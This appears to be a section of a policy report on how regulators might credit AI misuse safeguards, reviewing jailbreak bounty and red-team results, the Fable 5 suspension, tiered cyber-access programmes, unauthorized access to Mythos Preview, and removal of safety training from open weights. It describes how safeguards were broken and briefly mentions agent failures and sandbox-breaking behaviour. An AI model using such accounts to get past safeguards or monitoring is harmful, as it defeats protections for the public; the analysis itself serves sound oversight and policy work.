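The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, gives protective measures much broader credit when it decides the size of an emergency planning zone, the area where authorities prepare to shelter or evacuate people. The main zone around a large reactor extends about 10 miles. Under 10 CFR 50.160, which the NRC adopted in 2023, the developer of a small modular reactor or another new design can justify a smaller zone. The zone must include any area where people could receive a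 dose above 10 millisieverts over 96 hours and would need prompt protective action planned in advance. That dose is roughly what an American receives from natural sources in three years.

The dose calculation accounts for the likelihood of each accident, how much radioactive material would escape and how quickly, and the weather. A reactor that can cool itself without pumps or outside power may therefore qualify for a smaller zone. If the zone ends at the site boundary, NRC rules do not require a dedicated radiological emergency plan for the surrounding area.

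The NRC can give credit for a low likelihood of an accident, which EPA declined to do, because the NRC reviews each reactor design in detail before licensing it. Engineers also have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and pipes fail, although the newest designs have little operating history. The credit applies to only one duty, and the reactor is still licensed and inspected like any other. A May 2025 executive order gave the NRC 18 months to overhaul its regulations, so the details of the rule may change.

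### Four tests for a protective measure

Between them, these regulators ask four questions about a protective measure:

1. Would it survive the event that causes the harm?
2. Does it work without anyone or anything having to act?
3. Can the regulator enforce it?
4. Has someone verified that it is reliable?

Few measures pass all four tests, but a strong result on one can make up for a weak result on another. EPA credits a written limit on a tank's contents, even though it depends on staff to follow it, because breaking the limit is a violation. The NRC credits safety systems that must activate to work, as long as the developer can show how often they fail. A filter on a factory chimney can fail the first two tests and still lower the plant's class, because regulators can enforce its use and measure what comes out.

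The kind of harm explains much of this difference. If a chimney filter breaks for a day, it adds one day's pollution, which the owner can make up for by running fewer hours later, but a dike that breaks on the day of a spill has failed completely. Some misuse of AI, such as fraud or generating sexual images without consent, resembles pollution because it is frequent and fairly easy to count, so a regulator could reasonably credit an active safeguard that has a good measured record of preventing it. Help with a biological weapon is much closer to a chemical accident, because a single failure may be enough to cause the harm.

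The table applies the four tests to safeguards against that second kind of harm.

| Safeguard | Survives the event? | Works without action? | Enforceable? | Reliability verified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | No, if the event is a jailbreak or harmful retraining | Yes | Only for copies the developer runs | Against known attacks only |
| Classifiers | Not if someone steals the weights; uncertain against a new jailbreak | No | Yes, while the developer runs the model | Against known attacks, with repeated testing |
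| Access limits | Not if someone steals the weights | No, staff must vet users and close accounts | Yes, if the law fixes the limit | Through customer records and inspection |
| Filtered training data | Largely, unless someone supplies the missing knowledge | Yes | Yes, by requiring notice of further training | Only if testers try hard to restore the ability |

Jailbreaks attack refusal training directly, so crediting it in the worst case would be like crediting a dike that the spilled chemical would dissolve. This holds even though refusal training resembles a passive measure, since it is part of the weights and needs no staff or separate equipment.

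Classifiers are the closest equivalent of the chlorine scrubber. A regulator following EPA's method would ask the developer for two analyses. The first, the worst case, would assume that someone has stolen the weights and would consider only what is in them. The second, the alternative scenario, would assume that members of the public try to misuse the developer's own service, and would credit the classifier as far as tests support it. For the model with 100 units of inherent risk, the classifier could reduce the risk in the second analysis to 43 units but would have no effect on the first. The first analysis would set the designation, and the second could inform the duties on public misuse.

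Limiting access to a model resembles capping a factory's operating hours, and a regulator can check a list of approved customers about as easily as a factory's logbook. It is less like limiting a tank's contents, which reduces the amount of chemical that could be released, because restricting access leaves the model's abilities unchanged. An enforceable access limit is therefore a better reason to lighten duties to screen the public than to change the model's class.

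Among safeguards, filtered training data has the strongest case for affecting a designation. It changes the model itself, as the additive changed the acid, so a regulator can treat its effect as part of what the model can do. The European Commission already treats data curation this way. The refinery had tests showing that the additive worked. The equivalent for a model is the test described earlier, in which evaluators try to restore the missing ability. This test has to be more demanding than the refinery's because people may deliberately try to restore that ability after the model is released.

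## How well misuse safeguards have withstood attack

Since early 2025, developers and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have published many tests of classifiers and other safeguards on models that developers host themselves. Skilled testers have broken most of these safeguards, but on the best-defended topics this now takes them hours instead of minutes.

### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to stop universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions. A person with little training who wants to build a weapon needs correct answers to many questions in a row and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is of limited use. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden content in plain language, had an AI model generate examples of both, and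 trained classifiers on the examples.

Anthropic then invited 405 people, including experienced red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), to extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with a similar level of detail.

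A mistake in the software surrounding the classifier caused what first looked like a universal jailbreak in one report. The software briefly kept sending text to the user after the classifier had flagged it. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this.

The prototype in the 3,000-hour test refused far more requests than later versions did. Anthropic's improved version increased the share of ordinary traffic refused by only 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. On jailbreak attempts that Anthropic had kept out of training, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. The 3,000-hour result and the low refusal rate come from different systems, so they don't show that one system could achieve both. In a later public challenge, some participants' jailbreaks succeeded.

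In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four successive safeguard designs with eight questions and paid people who broke the safeguards. They counted an attack as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Attack effort | What attackers achieved |
|---|---|---|
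| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 695,000 queries | 13 high-risk attacks; four answered all eight questions at half detail, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 queries | 2 high-risk attacks; one answered all eight at half detail, after 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 queries | 5 high-risk attacks; none answered all eight in full detail |
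| Final version, with probes | Over 1,700 hours | No attack answered all eight in full detail |

The second design looks about twice as strong as the first, but the difference could easily be luck. It had two high-risk attacks in 226,000 queries, where the first design's rate would predict only about four. The third design makes the improvement more believable, because it had five attacks where the first design's rate would predict between ten and eleven. For the last two designs, the claim is that no attack matched an unguarded model on all eight questions, which is harder for an attacker than reaching half the detail.

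Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weak evidence about what specialists could do.

The final version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and cost about a fortieth as much to run as the second design. In the earlier incentive example, a developer would need a smaller credit, or none, to adopt a cheaper safeguard.

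### What the UK institute found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information almost as accurate as that from a similar model with no safeguards.

However, the effort needed to break safeguards had changed a great deal. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. The second took over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new technique. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the comparison tested only whether the models complied with requests, not whether a novice could have used the answers.

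Protection outside biology was much weaker. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, puts the time needed to break safeguards at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort developers put into building, testing and deploying them. This helps the case for rewarding safeguards, because developers with a reason to try harder could probably get better results.

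Developers have used these findings to fix their safeguards. Anthropic says it improved its filters using universal jailbreaks that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found in the company's defences. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak may become a less useful measure of how hard a system is to break.

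### GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* on 23 April 2026. AISI's testers developed a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards in six hours, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final configuration worked, so the public record contains no independent confirmation that the updates fixed the problem.

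In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce forbidden content in conversations like those of its ordinary users. The estimates exclude the classifiers and other layers around the model, so they probably understate how well the whole system prevents such content in ordinary use. They also provide little evidence of how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

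OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that got past the model's own refusals therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. According to its safety overview, OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that they still fail, which catches the return of old weaknesses but cannot reveal new ones. Astra refuses a wider range of borderline requests from accounts that OpenAI has flagged as high-risk, so testers could get different results from the same model depending on whether their account is flagged.

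### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 after unusually heavy testing. It reported that a bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first round. An outside partner tried harmful cyber requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. The partner tested only single requests, so the result does not cover an attacker who works gradually over a long conversation.

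Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so this explanation of the order comes only from Anthropic.

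Anthropic argued that the finding was minor because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It had also set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so that a jailbreak that got only slightly past the classifiers would reach nothing dangerous. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon technique had reached only this margin.

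Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objects that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. This is a fair objection to a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall, since Anthropic expects that people will eventually find universal ones. But a developer that has just lost its main product is badly placed to judge whether a finding is minor, and the two sides had no agreed scale for severity.

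Anthropic has since drafted a scale with its partners. It rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4 on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily someone else could find it.

The first criterion depends on what other models can do. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Lowering the score makes sense for an old flaw, but the same logic would also lower a jailbreak's score whenever a competitor released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even though the jailbreak could do as much damage as before. A regulator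 could use the scale to decide how urgently a developer must respond, but should be more cautious about using it to decide how much credit a safeguard deserves.

For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. If "critical severity" means the top level of the draft scale, this statement is narrower than the one about Fable 5 in June, because it does not rule out serious jailbreaks one level down. Fable 5.1 also has a wider safety margin.

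### What each measure can tell a regulator

A block rate is the share of attempts that a safeguard stops, so it depends on which attempts the tester makes. The rates of 95% for Anthropic's early classifiers, 91.5% for Astra and 99% for Fable 5's repair come from three different sets of attacks, and the set used for Fable 5's repair contained only one technique. These rates therefore can't be used to rank the three safeguards.

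The time needed to first break a safeguard depends on the attackers as well as the safeguard. Many people of varying skill contributed the 1,700 hours in Anthropic's bounty, while AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 came from specialists in breaking such systems. Chance also affects the result, so a second team might have needed three hours or thirty.

Coverage is the range of harmful topics that a safeguard addresses. Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block requests to write malware or develop exploits, but Anthropic excludes fraud and scams from their scope unless they involve malware or another cyber element. In the earlier formula for residual risk, coverage helps determine s, the share of risk the safeguard addresses, and the block rate helps determine e, the share of that risk it removes. A 99% block rate on biological weapons is therefore no reason to lighten a developer's duties on fraud.

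Time to repair is how long a weakness stays usable after someone reports it. Suppose attackers find a new universal jailbreak 90 days after each repair. If the developer fixes each one in 3 days, the safeguard is open about 3% of the time. If each fix takes 30 days, it is open 25% of the time. The measure misses weaknesses that nobody reports. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find such attacks itself. Fable 5's repair took less than three weeks, but the model was offline during that time, so nobody could use the weakness.

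### Why a 99% block rate may not be enough

An attacker who fails can try again. If a safeguard blocks each attempt with probability b and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − bⁿ.

With a 99% block rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Block rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 99.4% | Nearly 100% |
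| 99% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the chance of success below 5% over 100 attempts, a safeguard would have to block about 99.95% of them.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A classifier that blocks a request once will usually block it again, so an attacker who repeats nearly the same request 100 times has much less than the 63% chance of success that independent attempts would give. In the extreme case, 1% of attackers know a technique that always works and the other 99% never succeed. The average block rate is still 99%, but making 100 attempts instead of one doesn't improve an attacker's chance of success.

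Learning raises an attacker's overall chance of success. If the chance per attempt rises from 1% to 2% halfway through 100 attempts, the overall chance is 78% instead of 63%. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can also reuse it and share it, and the original block rate no longer applies to anyone who has it. Without one, an attacker may have to break the safeguard again at every step of a long project.

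Account bans cut the number of attempts. Suppose the developer closes an account after one in ten blocked attempts, chosen at random. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the chance that a blocked attempt ends in a ban, then

chance of success before a ban = p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (p) and a 10% chance of getting the account banned (d), an attacker has about a 9% chance of success per account, however many attempts they are willing to make. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 62%, almost the same as for 100 attempts with no bans. Bans therefore protect little unless the developer checks who is opening accounts.

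Strict bans also need a precise classifier. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Anthropic acknowledged that they sometimes caught harmless requests. A developer that closed accounts after a single block would therefore have shut out some legitimate customers.

### Does rising effort deserve credit?

This record could be read as showing that a safeguard that experts always break deserves no legal credit. For a mass-casualty weapon, a single success may be enough. The people most likely to carry out such an attack may also be the most patient and best funded, and a few hours of expert work would hardly slow down a state or a well-organised group. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, people without expertise can copy it until the developer responds.

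On the other reading, most people who would misuse a model are not experts and will give up long before seven hours. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, and only 10 have the skill and patience to get past a strong safeguard. The safeguard prevents 99% of the harm if all 1,000 would do equal harm, but only about half if those 10 would do half of it.

The UK AI Security Institute gives another reason to value partial protection. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so dangerous abilities will eventually spread to models with weak safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay this and create an "adaptation buffer" in which defenders can repair software or strengthen other protections. By this argument, a safeguard may be worth having now even if it will certainly fail in a year.

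The second reading is more convincing for common misuse by people of ordinary skill, such as a novice trying to write ransomware. It supports lighter duties related to that misuse, in proportion to how well the safeguards perform in tests. It is much less convincing for catastrophic attacks by capable groups, because the evidence of deterrence is about people who give up. A regulator should not treat seven hours of expert work as meaningful protection against an organisation that can pay experts for months.

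### Conditions for relying on a test

Before granting any credit for a safeguard, the regulator should state which attacker it has to stop, because "resistant to jailbreaks" is too vague to test. One usable standard might describe someone with a biology degree and no experience of attacking AI models, who has 40 hours, three accounts and any publicly available techniques. Another could describe a small team of specialists with automated tools. If a safeguard met only the first standard, the developer would get credit only for duties aimed at that kind of attacker.

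The test also has to be large enough. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the safeguards block at least about 99% of attempts. Supporting 99.9% takes about 3,000 failed attempts. Because attackers adapt, testing needs people who try to invent new techniques in addition to any fixed set of attempts.

Independent testers should repeat their tests after each major change, including each repair. AISI found a weakness in GPT-5.5 but could not confirm the fix. Regulators cannot count on developers to grant access voluntarily. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not test the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 before its release, although Anthropic had earlier given government testers early versions of its safeguards. Tests after release can still find problems, but by then the public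 is already using the model. A developer that wants credit for its safeguards should have to give testers access both before and after release.

Every test result should also have an expiry date. Within weeks of launching Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier to let more harmless requests through. The change was reasonable because the original had blocked most questions about biology, but a test of the original is weak evidence about its replacement. New attack techniques can also make a result out of date even when the developer changes nothing. AISI compared two systems released only six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to break them, so a one-year limit would probably be too long. Three months seems more sensible, and the credit should lapse sooner if the developer loosens the safeguard or someone reports a serious jailbreak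 that the developer has not yet fixed.

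## Whether API-only or tiered release should count as lower risk than open weights

Most of the safeguards in those tests run on the developer's servers, so the developer can no longer rely on them after publishing a model's weights. Whether this should change the model's designation depends on how much control hosting gives the developer in practice and how soon people can get the same abilities elsewhere.

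### What hosting allows and publication ends

A developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, block requests, close accounts, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer that publishes the weights loses all these powers over every downloaded copy. Anyone with a copy can retrain it, merge it with other models or connect it to tools without the developer knowing. A regulator may learn little from a safety test of the original about the versions people are using a month later.

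A developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly. Anthropic announced the suspension of Claude Fable 5 on the day the government's order arrived. No order could have withdrawn weights that people had already downloaded. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's analysis, calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Customers who had done nothing wrong also lost the model, so the firm advised companies to look for internal tools and automated agents that relied on Fable.

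A developer may also agree not to use some of its powers. Anthropic has exempted some customers from its usual 30-day data retention. Its programme for security professionals normally requires that Anthropic's staff can review automated safety flags, but they cannot yet do so on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* therefore limits the programme on Bedrock to customers already exempt from data retention. A regulator that gives credit for hosting should ask which powers the developer actually uses and whose servers the model runs on.

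### Ways around hosting

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. Toh and Jain cite a study in which researchers used such a service to remove a closed model's safety training. The provider can inspect the training data and withdraw the altered model, which it could not do with published weights. But while a provider offers fine-tuning without these checks, its hosted model has much the same weakness as an open one.

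Distillation, or training a copy on the model's answers, is another way around hosting. Anthropic says it happens on an industrial scale, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company also says the techniques it uses in Fable 5.2, released in November, reduced the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. A distiller who previously collected a million answers would still get 10,000 to 100,000, and might make up the difference by opening more accounts.

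False identities and resold access are harder to measure, because a successful impostor looks like an ordinary customer. Developers mostly respond by making logins harder to share or steal. An API key works for anyone who holds it, and Anthropic is phasing out API keys for its largest group of vetted security users. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual accounts in its own programme since September. These measures cannot stop an approved customer from running requests for someone else.

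### Project Glasswing and its successor

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for the work.

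In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members from more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. The new members reportedly included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

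In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried ten multi-stage cyber operations five times each under different levels of access.

| Access | Who can get it | Permitted work | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
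| Public | Anyone | Reviewing and patching code, finding flaws in one's own code | All 50 trials blocked at the first prompt |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Also malware analysis and incident investigation | 46 blocked, 4 completed |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Also authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | None blocked, 34 completed |
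| Specialized | A small group reviewed together with the US government | Also testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks | 67.6% completed with no safeguards |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) points out that the Red Team result, 68%, is effectively the same as the result without safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some Red Team requests, such as deploying ransomware, but safety at that tier depends almost entirely on whom Anthropic admits and how well it monitors them.

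Anthropic considers what an applicant does, whether it can confirm the applicant's identity, and whether a government could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic vets the organisation, and the organisation's administrators then decide which staff get access. Anthropic can later narrow or withdraw access.

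In the best-known failure, a small group bypassed this vetting and reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. The group guessed the model's web address and got in through a contractor's environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for the contractor, and the group based its guess on information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that the group had used the model ever since, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of harm to its core systems.

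More thorough checks on Glasswing's partners would not have stopped this group. The group's use also went undisturbed for two weeks, which suggests that Anthropic did not properly monitor that environment. A regulator should therefore count a developer's suppliers among the people who have access.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, which it split into two tiers in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models without the usual screening of cyber requests. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. Individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use and requires them to attest that their work is authorised.

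In OpenAI's test, the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together. Removing the screening for Blue users raised this to only 2.0%, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95%. Because of that training, its weights differ from the public model's, whereas Fable and Mythos share the same weights. Anyone who stole GPT-5.6-Cyber's weights would have little refusal training left to remove.

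On the European Commission's reading of a model's lifecycle, the public and restricted versions would probably still share a designation at either company.

In November, OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI says the model outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. GPT-6 Cyber checks in with OpenAI more often during high-risk work, and OpenAI monitors it for rule-breaking. OpenAI's best-known failures this year involved its own agents, not vetted customers, and the company says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

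### Does a small group with fewer safeguards lower total risk?

A restricted tier replaces safeguards on requests with selection of users. A simple estimate shows when this is a good exchange:

successful misusers = users × share who would misuse access × share who get past the safeguards.

Suppose a public service has 1 million users, 1 in 10,000 of whom would misuse it, and its safeguards stop 99% of those 100 misusers. One succeeds. Now suppose a vetted group uses the model without safeguards, and 1 in 10,000 of its users is malicious or has lost control of an account. With 200 users, the expected number of successful misusers is 0.02. With 10,000 users it is 1, the same as for the public service, and with 200,000 it is 20.

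Vetting should reduce the share of malicious users, which would allow a larger group for the same risk. But criminals have more reason to break into an account with unrestricted access. The group is also likely to grow, since Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need advanced cyber tools. A regulator should not assume that a tier that was safe with 200 members will still be safe with 20,000.

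Giving vetted users a version with fewer safeguards adds to the risk from the public version. This arrangement lowers total risk only if those users prevent more harm than the added access causes, or if the alternative was to give everyone the unrestricted model. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards bring extra risks from misuse and misalignment, but thinks defenders need access before attackers have similar tools.

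Glasswing's results give this argument some support. Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. The count comes from a survey of some partners, who classified their findings in different ways. In June, The Next Web noted that outside researchers had lacked the access needed to check Anthropic's claims about the model. A flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it, and Anthropic says checking and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them. Glasswing plausibly lowered total risk while it had a few hundred members responsible for critical software, but nobody has measured how many attacks it prevented.

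Developers can also share a model's results without giving users direct access to it, as Anthropic does with Claude Security, its code-scanning product. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky because users cannot steer the model towards an attack. The argument is sound as long as customers scan only their own code, since a list of flaws in someone else's software would help an attacker.

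### Removing safeguards from published weights

Toh and Jain collect several studies in which researchers removed safety training from open models. One team did so for Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, with less than $200 of computing. Another team needed only about 100 training examples. Even training on harmless data can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Retraining today's larger models would cost more, but probably still far less than building one.

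A developer who wants to publish a model safely has two main options. It can make the dangerous knowledge hard to restore, or show that the model would not be very dangerous even after determined retraining.

*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study of data filtering, tested the first option. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats. When they then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. This was more than ten times as much training as models protected by earlier methods, applied after training, could resist.

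That resistance would stop a casual attacker more reliably than a well-funded one. By the formula given earlier, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 11 hours on one A100 chip at its rated speed. The same attack on a 400-billion-parameter model would take about 27 days. Computing power is therefore a small obstacle, and collecting enough of the right text may be a larger one.

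Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out virology papers and keep most of a model's usefulness, but Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. Removing everything that contributes to that skill would make the model much worse at programming. Narrower limits may be possible. During Fable 5.2's training, Anthropic held back gains in certain AI research skills, and it says related coding abilities did not suffer. It has not published the weights, so outsiders cannot test how easily further training would restore those skills.

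OpenAI took the second approach before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. For biology, they trained it with web access on tasks related to creating threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges. The resulting models performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was itself below the company's High level in both areas. They were slightly better at biology than other open models but did not substantially advance what was already available. These results helped OpenAI decide to publish gpt-oss.

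A regulator learns roughly the same thing from this kind of test as from testing a hosted model with its safeguards off, so it can use one capability scale for both release modes. An open model that stays below the threshold after determined retraining can be placed in a lighter class without any credit for safeguards. But the test covers only the methods and tools that existed when OpenAI ran it. If someone finds a better method a year later, the developer cannot recall the model.

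### How much time restricted release buys

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that lag is counted from April, an open model would match Mythos Preview's abilities around August. In June Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. The two estimates measure different things, and Epoch's is an average lag in general ability, which may not hold for hacking.

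A four-month advantage matters, since Glasswing's partners found their 129,000 vulnerabilities in about that time, but it is too short to justify a lasting change in a model's class. The EU makes a provider wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider some designations, so a lighter class based on restricted release could outlast the advantage that justified it.

The short lag also supports the marginal-risk argument, which holds that regulators should judge an open model by how much it adds to the harm people could already do with other models, search engines and textbooks. If an equally capable open model is already available, a stricter designation for the next one would burden its developer and protect almost nobody. Toh and Jain note that a 2024 US government report found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, though it recommended building the capacity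 to monitor them and act later.

Marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists, is a fair test of one release but can miss the combined effect of many. If each of ten successive models raises the existing risk by 5%, total risk rises by 63% (1.05¹⁰), even though no single developer has added much. Marginal risk also depends on what the release is compared with. Mythos-level abilities already exist, but only vetted users may have them without safeguards, so an open model with the same abilities would give criminals something new.

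### What open models offer

People can run an open model on their own machines without sending private data to anyone. They can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and researchers can examine it and repeat one another's experiments. Open models also reduce dependence on a few suppliers. Hosted models can quickly become unavailable, as companies that had bought Fable 5 found in June.

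Tiered access gives those suppliers further power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that security researchers have complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed. Restrictions on hosted models are less effective if attackers can avoid them this way.

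In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) warned in September that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". Lehane is head of global affairs at OpenAI, which sells hosted models and has published open ones. He argues that obligations should follow capabilities and risks, and that most open models compete on cost, control and speed instead of trying to match the frontier. This is a good reason not to put every open model in a heavier class, but it is weaker for open models that do match the frontier, and Lehane expects open models to come increasingly close to today's best.

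### When the rules were stricter for closed models

The AI Diffusion Rule, a US export rule of January 2025, treated closed models more strictly than open ones. It required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

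The exemption makes sense because the rule was meant to keep the most advanced models away from rival states. Export controls on secret weights might achieve this, but a licence cannot keep published weights inside a country. Officials also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. However, the same distinction would be perverse in a rule meant to prevent misuse, because a developer could escape the controls by giving the weights to everyone.

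The June 2026 order against Fable 5 also targeted a hosted model. Governments may find closed models easier to regulate because someone can still switch them off, but how easily a rule can be enforced on a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is.

### Four ways to treat release mode

A lighter designation for API-only models would reward developers for keeping the ability to intervene after release. But many of the most capable models, including Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, are available only through an API, so the lighter class would contain the models that most need attention. The designation would also depend on a choice the developer can change at any time by publishing the weights, and publication cannot be undone.

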